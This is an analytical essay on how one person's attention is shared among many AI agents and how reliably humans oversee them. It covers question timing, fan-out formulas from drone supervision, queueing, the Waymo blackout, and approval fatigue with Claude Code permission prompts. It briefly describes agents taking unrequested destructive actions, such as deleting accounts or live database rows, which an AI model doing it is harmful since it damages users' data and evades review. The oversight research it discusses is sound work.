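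The saving of 0.05 is small and would disappear if the interruption fee were 1.1 instead of 1. But the pattern extends beyond this example. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an additional unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried. Withdrawal always produced a saving on the task, of 1.9% to 6.6% on average, and in 19% to 40% of cases the person could also expect to answer more questions. The same patterns hold for four agents sharing one person.

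An interface that pauses an agent as soon as it asks a question, as in the Codex example with the time zone and the discount, prevents these savings. The agent needs to be able to continue its other work, and the software needs to remove a question from the developer's list once the agent finds the answer.

### What a count of questions can measure

Wang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't judge agents or interfaces only by how rarely they ask. In their example, a team that counted answers would find that withdrawal had increased the developer's workload by half. The team might switch withdrawal off, and every task would then take longer.

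A count measures how much of a person's attention the agents take up. It also allows a fair comparison between agents that achieve the same result on the same tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 did in Edwards and Schuster's test. If the results differ, the count can't show which agent used the person's time better.

It helps to count sent, withdrawn and answered questions separately, because a developer gets a notification for a withdrawn question but spends no time thinking of an answer. If an agent withdraws many of its questions, making the notifications quieter may work better than telling the agent to ask less.

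### Acting on a guess

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that the agent recognizes the right fact when it finds it. In the shop, an agent might find last year's discount rule in an old test file, take it for the current one, and withdraw a question that the developer would have answered correctly. In a trial on purchasing tasks, real language-model agents recognized all 91 sets of documents that contained the required fact and rejected all 276 that didn't. But each document stated its status, revision and issuer, which old test files rarely do. Wang and colleagues say that the trial doesn't test the assumption in general. They also assume that agents know in advance how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available.

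The most important assumption is that an agent never acts on a guess. Real agents guess constantly, and it can be the best choice. Suppose the agent in the last example, with one unit of other work, could guess the missing fact correctly 70% of the time. It would finish in one period, with a 30% chance of having to redo something. On average, that is better than the equivalent of 3.55 periods of delay, as long as the repair adds less than 8.5 periods. Fixing a wrong time zone in the sales report would probably add less than that, provided someone notices the mistake, but undoing a mistaken deletion of the accounts wouldn't.

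A wrong guess also takes more work to repair as the agent builds on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers took 84 tasks with missing details and ran each one repeatedly with three or four models, for more than 6,000 runs. The agents couldn't ask questions, but in some runs the researchers supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agents had the full instructions from the start or never got the detail.

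The detail might concern the goal (what to deliver), the input (where to find the data) or a constraint (a rule the result must follow). A fourth category, background knowledge, had too few tasks for firm conclusions. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail and type of task | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
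|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool-use tasks, agents needed a missing goal early. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% mark came after the first step or two. An answer at that point helped almost as much as full instructions, but by the 30% mark about three quarters of the benefit was lost. In one task, the user wanted a file suitable for a spreadsheet, and the agents chose the wrong format. Halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps.

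Asking about missing inputs lost its value more gradually. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming a table, the agents explored the database and usually found the right table. This fits Wang and colleagues' model, since an agent can look up an input, while often only the user knows the goal.

In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tasks, telling the agent its goal as late as the 90% mark still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71, about two thirds of the full benefit. This contradicts their summary, which says that an answer past the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The late answer probably helped because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. A developer with coding agents should therefore still answer a late question, although the agent may have wasted some work. In these tasks, wasted steps rose from 0.7 when the answer came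 at the 10% mark to 10.4 at the 90% mark.

The individual figures are rough because each rests on about 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. Some scores with a late answer are higher than those with full instructions, probably by chance. A third set of tasks, based on office work, showed little about timing because the agents mostly failed even with full instructions.

Gulati and colleagues also used those office tasks to test when agents ask if they have the choice. They ran 100 sessions with each of three models and warned the models that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked almost four times as many questions. The models differ in too many ways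 for these results to show that Claude's questions were better, and newer models may time their questions differently.

Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within their first few steps and raise questions about inputs before the halfway point. This advice is sensible for a single agent and easy to put into its instructions. But if the developer starts twenty agents at once and all of them follow it, up to twenty questions could arrive within minutes.

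## How one person's attention is shared among many agents

If twenty questions arrive together and each takes three minutes, the developer needs an hour to answer them all, and most of the agents wait much longer than three minutes. Robotics researchers met the same problem when they tried to work out how many robots one person could look after.

### How many machines one person can handle

The usual estimate is *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can run effectively. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula as

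fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without help before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to bring it back up to that level. If a robot works for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, is 30/3 + 1 = 11. While the first robot works, the operator has just enough time to help the other ten.

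That schedule leaves the operator no spare time at all. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, and a 70% limit would cut the eleven robots to seven. The formula also assumes that the operator notices at once when a robot needs help and is free to start. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a robot waits:

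fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is helping others or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. If it spends two minutes in the queue and its trouble goes unnoticed for five, the estimate falls from 11 to 30/10 + 1 = 4.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each run four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits in the formula reduced the estimated number of aircraft per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned of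 busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users spent so much time improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed immediate help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

An alert can remove much of this unnoticed time. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. When the robot followed a route by itself and gave no signal if it got stuck, people took significantly longer to notice that it had stopped than when they steered it themselves. With an alarm and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared. A request from an agent also works as an alert, so the largest delay in the aircraft experiment should mostly disappear for requests, but it remains when an agent is in trouble and doesn't ask.

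The developer still has to remember what the agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of the interaction time and say they couldn't measure it separately. For a developer who turns from the sales report to the payment bug, remembering could easily take most of the three minutes.

Several research groups have also directly tested how many vehicles a person can manage. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine sets of results. One person managed only one or two aircraft when they had to do either the navigation or the mission planning without help. They managed four or five when software helped with navigation and proposed most mission decisions for approval, and eight to twelve in the most automated systems.

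Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link that last rise to software that acts unless a person vetoes the action. But in the study with the highest number, one operator directed twelve cruise missiles and still approved the mission decisions, while the missiles did all their own navigation. This suggests that a designer can let one person direct more agents by fully automating the routine decisions, and still ask for approval of the important ones.

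All of these studies used simulations, and an expert observer generally judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable. On a stricter measure that added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number of aircraft was lower, between two and four, and performance got much worse beyond about five.

The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on what the person has to do for each one. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) studied experienced military operators. They found it exhausting to monitor the technical condition of five aircraft with a paper checklist, but could monitor 15 to 17 when each aircraft had a single status icon. When the display also helped them trace the cause of each fault, they managed only ten, because the tracing took time. When they had to run the missions themselves, their limit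 was three aircraft, even with extra software tools. Some operators who were given four ignored one of the video feeds.

Coloured dots like Groth's might therefore let the developer keep track of fifteen agents, but the developer may still be unable to answer all their questions.

### Why delay grows so fast near full load

Fan-out treats waiting time as a fixed number, but the wait depends on how busy the person is. A simple queue shows how strongly. Suppose requests arrive independently at random times, and answers take three minutes on average but vary in length. If *S* is the average time per answer and *ρ* is the load, meaning the share of time the person spends answering, the average time from a request to the end of its answer is

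T = S / (1 − ρ)

| Requests per hour | Load | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |

The last three requests per hour quadruple the delay. At 95% load, the person has only three spare minutes an hour to work off a backlog. If five extra requests arrive, adding 15 minutes of work, the backlog takes about five hours to clear, compared with about half an hour at 50% load. If every answer took exactly three minutes rather than varying in length, the wait before an answer would be half as long, but it would rise just as steeply with load.

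In a fleet of twenty, the queue can't grow without limit, because an agent that stops to wait doesn't ask anything new. Instead, the delay leaves agents idle. The next table uses the earlier figures of 30 minutes of work and 3 minutes of help, with both varying at random, and assumes that an agent stops working when it asks for help.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average time to an answer | Average number of agents at work |
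|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 6.3 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 9.4 minutes | 8.4 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 30 minutes | 10.0 |

With eleven agents, the number that fan-out allows, an answer takes three times as long as it would without a queue. Adding nine more agents triples the delay again, but adds only as much work as 1.6 agents that never had to wait. A developer with twenty such agents would lose almost nothing by closing several, and could gain much more by giving each agent clearer instructions, so that it works for an hour before it needs help, or by letting agents do other work while they wait for an answer.

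### When many machines ask at once

These averages assume that agents ask their questions independently. If twenty agents each ask one three-minute question at a random time in an eight-hour day, the load is only 12.5% and an agent waits an average of about three and a half minutes for its answer. If they all ask at nine o'clock because the test server is down, the average wait is over half an hour, although the developer's total work is the same.

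Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage caused what Waymo calls "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers long enough to add to the congestion.

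The cars operated well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that requests built up as the outage continued into the evening. Slow answers then left some cars standing at junctions. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stops, the car drove on without anyone coming to move it. The figures don't separate cars waiting for an answer from cars stuck in the jammed streets.

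Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo said at the hearing that the same surge in requests had slowed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who respond to specific requests from the cars with advice that the car can accept or reject. They don't watch the vehicles. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars. If an answer takes one minute, the fan-out formula allows this ratio only if each car goes at least 42 minutes between requests. That may well be true on a normal day. But a staffing ratio based on the average day doesn't account for a power cut, when a car can meet another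 dark traffic light within minutes and neglect time drops sharply for hundreds of cars at once.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, who helped derive the correction to the fan-out formula, said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

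At the hearing, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for a much larger workforce that Waymo could draw on in emergencies. Waymo's first technical remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars. It now sends the whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Extra staff would have little to do on most days, while sending this information to another car costs almost nothing. But the change also removes some human checks, so it's worthwhile only if the cars' own judgment was usually right when they asked for confirmation.

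Grouping requests is an even more promising remedy for the developer's fleet. Each dark junction has its own traffic, but twenty agents asking about the same broken test server all need the same answer. If the software recognizes this, the developer spends three minutes on the problem instead of an hour. But the software may also group questions that only look alike, and then a sensible answer for one agent is wrong for the other nineteen.

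### Adding a second person

When requests exceed what one person can answer, the developer can bring in a colleague, and someone then has to decide who gets which question. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe proposed that a team of aircraft should choose among several people by their skills and by what each is doing. Suppose the developer could advise on the payment bug in three minutes but has five requests of the same length to answer first, while a colleague needs ten minutes and is free. The colleague will finish after 10 minutes and the developer after 18. The choice may be different for the discount rule, because the colleague may not have the authority to decide it.

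Sharing a queue can shorten delays a great deal. Suppose two developers each have a fleet that keeps them busy 80% of the time. With separate queues, an agent waits 15 minutes on average for an answer. If the developers combine the queues and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to 8.3 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But they also get questions about agents they haven't been following. If this adds 20 seconds to the average time they spend answering a request, the whole benefit disappears, because both are then busy almost 90% of the time.

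People who share work also have to coordinate it. Porat and colleagues compared teams of three, who shared three aircraft, with single operators who ran three aircraft using extra software tools. The teams missed 1% of the vehicles that left a building they were watching, and the single operators missed 3%. However, the teams had a 25% rate of duplicate reports, compared with 8% for the single operators, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operators took three and a half. Porat and colleagues conclude that one operator tends to do better when the tasks are similar or the areas overlap, and a team does better otherwise.

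This is a good reason to route questions by subject. The checkout agent and the agent that writes the invoice template both need the discount rule, so their questions about it should go to the same person. Otherwise two people may give reasonable but different answers, and the invoices won't match the checkout page.

### Which question to answer first

The order in which staff answer also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may need to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

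The simplest rule is to start with the question whose delay would do the most harm. Wang and colleagues show that this is optimal when every answer takes equally long, the agents have no other work, and only the person can supply the missing facts. The choice is harder if any of these conditions fails. For example, a robot may recover by itself, or its situation may get worse while the operator helps another.

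*Scalable operator allocation for multirobot assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) treats sharing one operator's attention among many robots as a *restless bandit* problem, in which each robot's state keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. Under certain conditions, the operator can use a *Whittle index*, which scores each robot based only on its own state, and help the robot with the highest score. We can think of the score as the largest penalty for using the operator's attention at which helping that robot would still be worthwhile. A team of 80 robots then needs only 80 separate calculations, instead of one that covers every combination of their states.

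Software agents complicate this, because an agent can search for an answer while the person is busy with another question. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone can then always give the best order. Their example has three tasks, which we can fit to the shop:

| Question | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 4 | 75% |
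| Time zone | 1 | 10% |
| Inactive accounts | 0.5 | 0% |

The developer is always available and can answer one question per period. An agent can make one search per period, which determines whether the answer it needs is in the records. Each search carries a penalty of 0.01, and each question with its answer carries a penalty of 0.1. The agents have no other work.

Suppose first that only the discount and time zone questions are open. The first period costs 5 in delay and 0.11 in fees, whichever question the developer answers. If the developer answers the discount question first, the time zone agent searches and has a 90% chance of failing and needing an answer in the second period, which costs 1.1. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. If the developer answers the time zone question first, the discount agent's search has a 25% chance of failing, which costs 4.1. The expected total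 is then 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135, so the developer should answer the discount question first.

Now add the question about the inactive accounts, which only the developer can answer. These are the expected costs for each choice of first answer:

| The developer first answers | Two open questions | Three open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| Time zone | 6.135 | 7.360 |
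| Inactive accounts | – | 7.860 |

The best order has reversed, so the time zone question should now go first. The first period adds 5.61 to the total in either order. If the discount comes first, there is a 90% chance that both other questions still need an answer, which adds 2.2. In the remaining 10% of cases, only the question about the accounts is left, which adds 0.6. The total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.65. If the time zone comes first, there is a 75% chance that the discount agent finds its own answer and the developer can turn to the accounts immediately, which adds 0.6. If the agent doesn't find its own answer, the rest adds 5.2. The total is 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36.

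The discount and the time zone are the same in both cases. A score for each task would have to rank the discount above the time zone in the first case and below it in the second, which is impossible if the score ignores the third task. The loss from the wrong order is small here, about 4%, and Wang and colleagues say scores can still be useful as an approximation.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

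An exact solution would have to consider every combination of the tasks' conditions, and that number grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. Wang and colleagues' alternative, the *Pairwise Coordination Policy*, considers the tasks only singly and in pairs. It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if its agent had the person to itself. Then it calculates the lowest cost for every pair of tasks that share the person. The amount by which a pair's cost exceeds the two separate costs is the price of sharing. The estimate for the whole fleet is

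estimated cost = sum of the single-task costs + sum of the prices for all pairs

For example, suppose two agents can only wait for the developer, who is available half the time. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The developer should answer the agent with the larger loss first. The other agent then waits two more periods on average, so sharing the developer adds an average loss of 2.

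In each period, the policy compares plans for who should ask, who should search and which question the person should answer. It chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Twenty agents form only 190 pairs, so the calculation is quick. In runs with 48 tasks, a decision took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

The estimate can miss congestion that only appears among three or more agents. Suppose three agents each have two periods of other work, and the developer is always available. Any two of them can get their answers before that work runs out, so the estimate for every pair is zero. But with all three, the last answer comes one period late. To guard against this, the policy has a question answered now whenever two plans look equally good. When Wang and colleagues reversed this tie-breaking rule, the policy's largest excess over the optimum rose from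 1.87% to 15.2%.

They tested the policy on 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, few enough that they could calculate the best possible result. The cases varied in how often the person was available, how likely and costly searches were, and how much other work the agents had.

| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
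| Same method without the price of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, highest wait cost first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The simple rules do badly, but most of the improvement over them comes from making sensible decisions about each agent separately. The price of sharing saved only another 1.1% on average. It helped most when the cost of searching was high, because an agent that considers only its own interest then doesn't search, ignoring that a successful search would also free the person for the other agents. In the cases with four tasks, the highest search cost and no other work, it saved 3.9%. With the lowest search cost, it saved almost nothing, since every agent searched anyway.

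Larger fleets gain more from the price of sharing. Wang and colleagues simulated 56 cases with 4 to 48 tasks, and the average saving from it rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. With 48 tasks, the full policy saved 59% compared with always asking in order of wait cost. Nobody can calculate the lowest possible cost at that size, so these figures show that the policy beats the alternatives but not how close it comes to the optimum.

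Wang and colleagues also compared the policies on purchasing tasks with real language-model agents. Each of four agents had to choose a supplier without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. The agents could search documents for it or ask a simulated person, a script that always gave the right answer. The researchers ran ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings. The table shows the average costs.

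| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without the price of sharing | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

When the person was always available and searches were heavily penalized, the policy did no better than always asking, because both sent one question per period and never searched. When searches were lightly penalized, accounting for the sharing of the person's attention made little difference. The savings of 2.0% and 2.5% in those settings are probably mostly luck, since the model predicts 0.0% and 0.6%.

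The price of sharing mattered only when the person was rarely available and searches were costly. In those conditions it saved 11.2% on average, close to the model's prediction of 9.4%, although the savings varied widely between sets of tasks. With the price applied, the agents made an average of 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, instead of asking all four questions and never searching.

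A coding agent can usually search a project's files in seconds, so a developer at a desk with a few agents has little to gain from such a policy. The policy is more promising for large fleets whose operator is often away and whose searches are slow or expensive. Even there, it needs reasonable estimates of the person's availability. In a test with four tasks, underestimating that availability by 20 percentage points raised the policy's average excess cost to 0.74%, compared with 0.53% for the version without the price of sharing.

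The model also simplifies how people answer by allowing one answer per period and assuming that being available now doesn't make a person more likely to be available in the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often sit down and answer several questions in a row, in which case agents should have their questions ready when the session starts. The model leaves out the effort of changing subjects, so the developer might have to go from the discount rule to the payment bug and back to the invoices.

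## How well people review what they are asked to approve

The developer may answer quickly without checking the request carefully. If they approve the deletion script without reading it, it deletes the accounts just as it would have if the agent had never asked. Operators of uncrewed vehicles have the same difficulty, and researchers have measured how well these operators check what a machine tells them.

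### What false alarms did to pilots

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft. The pilots reported on targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm for these failures and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded falsely three times and missed one failure, while a fourth group's sounded falsely once and missed three.

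When the pilots had little else to do, every group noticed every failure. The table shows the results when they were busy inspecting something on the ground.

| Alarm | Failures noticed | Time until the pilot looked at the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4 seconds |

Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms or to misses noticed fewer failures than busy pilots with no alarm, and false alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Pilots who had learned to distrust the alarm were slow to look, then spent about seven more seconds checking the gauges before they responded. The percentages behind these comparisons are rough because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot saw few failures.

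Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, repeated the comparison with many more alarm errors. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge, which failed in 40 of 80 trials. For one group, the alarm sounded at every failure but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. They also wrongly confirmed 35% of the false alarms.

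Students whose alarm gave false alarms also did worse at their other task. They followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. Those glances were irrational, since their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system.

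In that experiment, 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were real. In the earlier fleet example, only 8% of the requests mattered, so the developer has much more reason to stop paying attention than the students had. A pilot can ignore an alarm, which leaves a fault uncorrected. But a permission request holds up the agent until somebody answers it, and the quickest way to get rid of it is to click "yes", which lets the agent run the command.

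### When the machine is usually right

People may also stop checking because a machine's suggestions are usually good. Accepting them without looking for evidence against them is called *automation bias*. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell looked for it in their four-aircraft simulation. Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the mission, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft attacked it.

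The operators destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session. Operators who could only veto an attack made more of these mistakes than those who had some software help but fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to automation bias, but the evidence is thin because only three people used each version and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Operators with the least software help also made more mistakes than those with some help, and they can't have been leaving the decision to fire to a computer.

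Cummings and Mitchell also summarize two studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four simulated aircraft. In the first, operators performed best and understood the situation best when the software needed their consent before it acted. In the second, requiring consent had no such advantage over letting the software act unless the operator vetoed it. The aircraft experiments therefore don't settle whether people check an action more carefully when they have to approve it than when they can only stop it.

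*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a task closer to a permission request. People guided a robot convoy of three vehicles while a software agent proposed route changes, which they could accept or reject. The agent was right 66% of the time, according to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, which describes the same task. When participants knew only about their current route, an explanation of the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept bad proposals. Adding details that made the situation ambiguous made them more likely to accept bad proposals again. In another experiment, where participants also had information about the proposed route, the explanation made little difference.

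So an explanation seems to help most when the reviewer has no other way to judge a proposal, and a longer explanation may be worse than a short one. For the deletion script, the agent might state how many accounts it will delete and whether a backup exists, and leave out its reasoning about database tidiness. But the convoy agent was wrong one time in three, which must have kept people fairly alert. People reviewing a coding agent that is wrong one time in a hundred have much less reason to check its work.

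### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default for Claude Code customers on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists among the reasons that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and said that clicking through so many prompts causes approval fatigue.

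A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose a user should refuse 10 of 1,000 commands. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, which is a higher rate than that of real users. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random would approve 97% and would most likely stop none of the ten. A reviewer who refuses those ten and another 20 as a matter of taste would also approve 97%. To tell the last two apart, we would have to know which commands they refused.

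Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but contrasts them with the plans Claude presents before starting work, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that users are quite willing to disagree with the agent, but not that they read plans more carefully, because a plan contains many choices and users may reject it over any one of them. The developer might reject a plan for the checkout page because of the discount rule, but would have no similar reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

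Users' settings are better evidence. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of these users may have been working on copies they didn't mind losing, but people are unlikely to go to such trouble to avoid prompts they find useful.

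### One dangerous command among many

To measure how well people review commands, a researcher has to plant a command that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands.

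The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for their disagreements allow us to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a person and the software had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the software alone.

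These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much less likely a command is to be dangerous once it has been approved. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and a person stops 13.6% of those and approves everything else. Then 0.87% of the approved commands are still dangerous. With a reviewer that stops 89%, the share falls to 0.11%.

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped only about 5%. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse as sessions get longer. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start. If so, the figures exaggerate how much any one person tires.

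The figure for early prompts is the more worrying of the two. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire, so approval fatigue can explain only the further drop in the share they caught, from 17% to 5%.

There are good reasons to doubt that developers perform this badly at work. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no project of their own to lose and approving a risky command was less foolish than it would be on a company's database. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or just quicker to finish the coding task. With over a thousand testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way.

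These doubts probably don't reverse the result, because the gap is so wide. Even if people caught four times as much when reviewing their own projects, they would still catch only 54%. But an average isn't much evidence of how well the best reviewers do. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

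Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions came from people's own projects, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result is consistent with the tester study but doesn't confirm its numbers.

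The testers' results weaken the case for flagging liberally. In the earlier example, ten decisions a day mattered. The liberal detector caught nine of them with 108 requests, and the strict one caught six with 16. Suppose all ten concern dangerous actions, and the developer stops 17% of those that appear in the first fifty requests and 5% of those that appear later. The developer would then stop about 0.95 dangerous actions a day with the liberal detector and about 1.02 with the strict one. The extra 92 requests would not help the developer stop more dangerous actions, even if those actions were account deletions. They would still be worthwhile if an automated reviewer answered them, because auto mode blocked the same share of commands however long the session lasted.

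This problem should be less common with clarification questions, since the developer can't answer "Which discounts can a customer combine?" with a reflexive yes. That advantage is lost if the agent asks a yes-or-no question instead, such as "Shall I add the two discounts together?"

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users mostly don't respond to the many prompts by reading more carefully. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose as they gained experience. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

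Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from new users checking each action in advance to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about ten turns in eleven run without interrupting.

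Part of the increase may not be additional oversight. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing one, but those who have switched off approvals can only interrupt, so the same correction appears in the data as an interruption. Turns without approval stops may also contain more work, and so more to correct. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections, so a higher rate mainly shows that users are steering the work. To learn whether they would also stop a dangerous command, someone would have to repeat the planted-command test on people who supervise by interrupting.

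Interrupting also gets harder as the fleet grows, because a developer with twenty agents isn't looking at nineteen of them at any given moment.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

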